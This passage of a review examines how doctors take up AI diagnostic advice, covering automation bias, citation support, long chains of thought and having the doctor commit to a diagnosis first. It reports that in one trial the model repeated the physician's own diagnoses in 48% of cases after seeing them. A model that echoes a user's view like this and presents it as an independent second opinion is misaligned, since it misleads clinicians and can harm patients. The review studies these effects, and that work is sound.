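| Physician wrong, system right: adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, system wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

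This fits the critics' prediction that apparent support makes doctors more willing to accept both right and wrong advice. Doctors have some reason to respond this way. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, the system was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw support for its answer and 65.8% of the time when they didn't. Those figures imply that it gave about 24 wrong answers, 11 of which seemed to have support. A doctor who trusts answers that seem supported will usually be right, but will probably miss nearly half of the errors.

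However, the researchers didn't randomise how well the sources supported the answer. They asked physicians to judge the sources without regard to whether the answer was correct, but a physician who already found the answer convincing may have read the source more generously. Some questions may also have been harder because their sources made a good case for the wrong option. Only 48 decisions involved a physician who was right and a system that was wrong. A citation is also evidence from outside the model, so doctors may give it more weight than they give the model's own reasoning.

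*Deciphering Diagnoses* (Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov, 2023) tested model-written explanations with only three doctors. The explanations made the doctors agree more often with the diagnoses they were given, although 5% to 30% of the model's outputs contained potential errors. Outside medicine, *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) cites research in which highlighting parts of a chain of thought helped people recognise right answers but could also make wrong ones persuasive.

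In the radiology trial, by contrast, step-by-step reasoning did not noticeably increase how often radiologists followed wrong advice compared with a diagnosis alone, although this result is very uncertain because it rests on four cases. Doctors can also over-rely on advice that comes without reasoning. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggested categories that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. These losses were far larger than in the trials with language models, even though the suggestions included no written steps.

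The first ten suggestions in that experiment were correct, to build the readers' confidence. Doctors may therefore accept an error more because earlier suggestions were right than because of how the error is written. The review calls it plausible that fluent text makes over-reliance more likely, but notes that none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

Experience may also matter. Lack and colleagues cite dermatology experiments in which lay people who saw explanations were more prone to automation bias, while experienced physicians better resisted incorrect advice. A junior doctor working alone at night probably falls between these two groups, and is also the person most likely to consult a model.

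### How much a doctor can read

A full chain of thought reveals influences that a visible response leaves out, but it takes longer to read. The radiologists had no time limit and fewer than 200 words to read per case, while a reasoning model can write thousands.

*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) reports that people who checked long chains of thought on non-medical tasks found them repetitive and poorly organised. Some looked for errors in the initial plan, while others looked in the key assumptions or results. A template could help by putting the same information in the same place every time, but the study didn't test one on clinical cases.

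In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), conducted at a primary care clinic, the researchers withheld the model's reasoning from the doctors, largely because the doctors could not have reviewed it before seeing the patient. The researchers also think that showing it to them would probably not improve diagnosis, since neither the confidence nor the uncertainty expressed in it was related to accuracy. They inferred this from the model's text, as no doctor in the study read the reasoning.

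### Letting the doctor go first

Asking doctors to commit to a diagnosis before they see the model's has been proposed as a remedy for over-reliance, but the evidence so far is not encouraging. Bihorac describes a trial in which 70 US physicians averaged 85% for reasoning when the AI gave the first opinion and 82% when the physicians gave it, a difference that wasn't significant. In another experiment, 48 physicians listened to heart sounds while an AI became steadily less reliable. Recording their own judgement first did not improve their overall accuracy.

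Having the doctor answer first can also undermine the model's second opinion if the model sees the doctor's answer. In an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges from the trial with 70 physicians, the AI's answer contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it had answered first. A differential diagnosis in a template could look like independent confirmation when the model has mostly repeated the doctor's list. The simplest precaution is to leave the doctor's diagnosis out of the prompt.

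An AI tool can also put the steps to the doctor as questions. Bihorac cites a preprint from China in which one tool asked medical students to explain their reasoning and gave no answers, while another answered on request. A week after the researchers withdrew the tools, 24.6% of the students who had started with questions alone solved a difficult case, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask for answers from the start and 9% of those who had worked without AI. The result comes from a single case, and the analysis left out more than a fifth of the randomised students. The study also measured what students learned, so it doesn't show whether answering such questions about a current patient improves a doctor's diagnosis, which is what a hospital would want to know.
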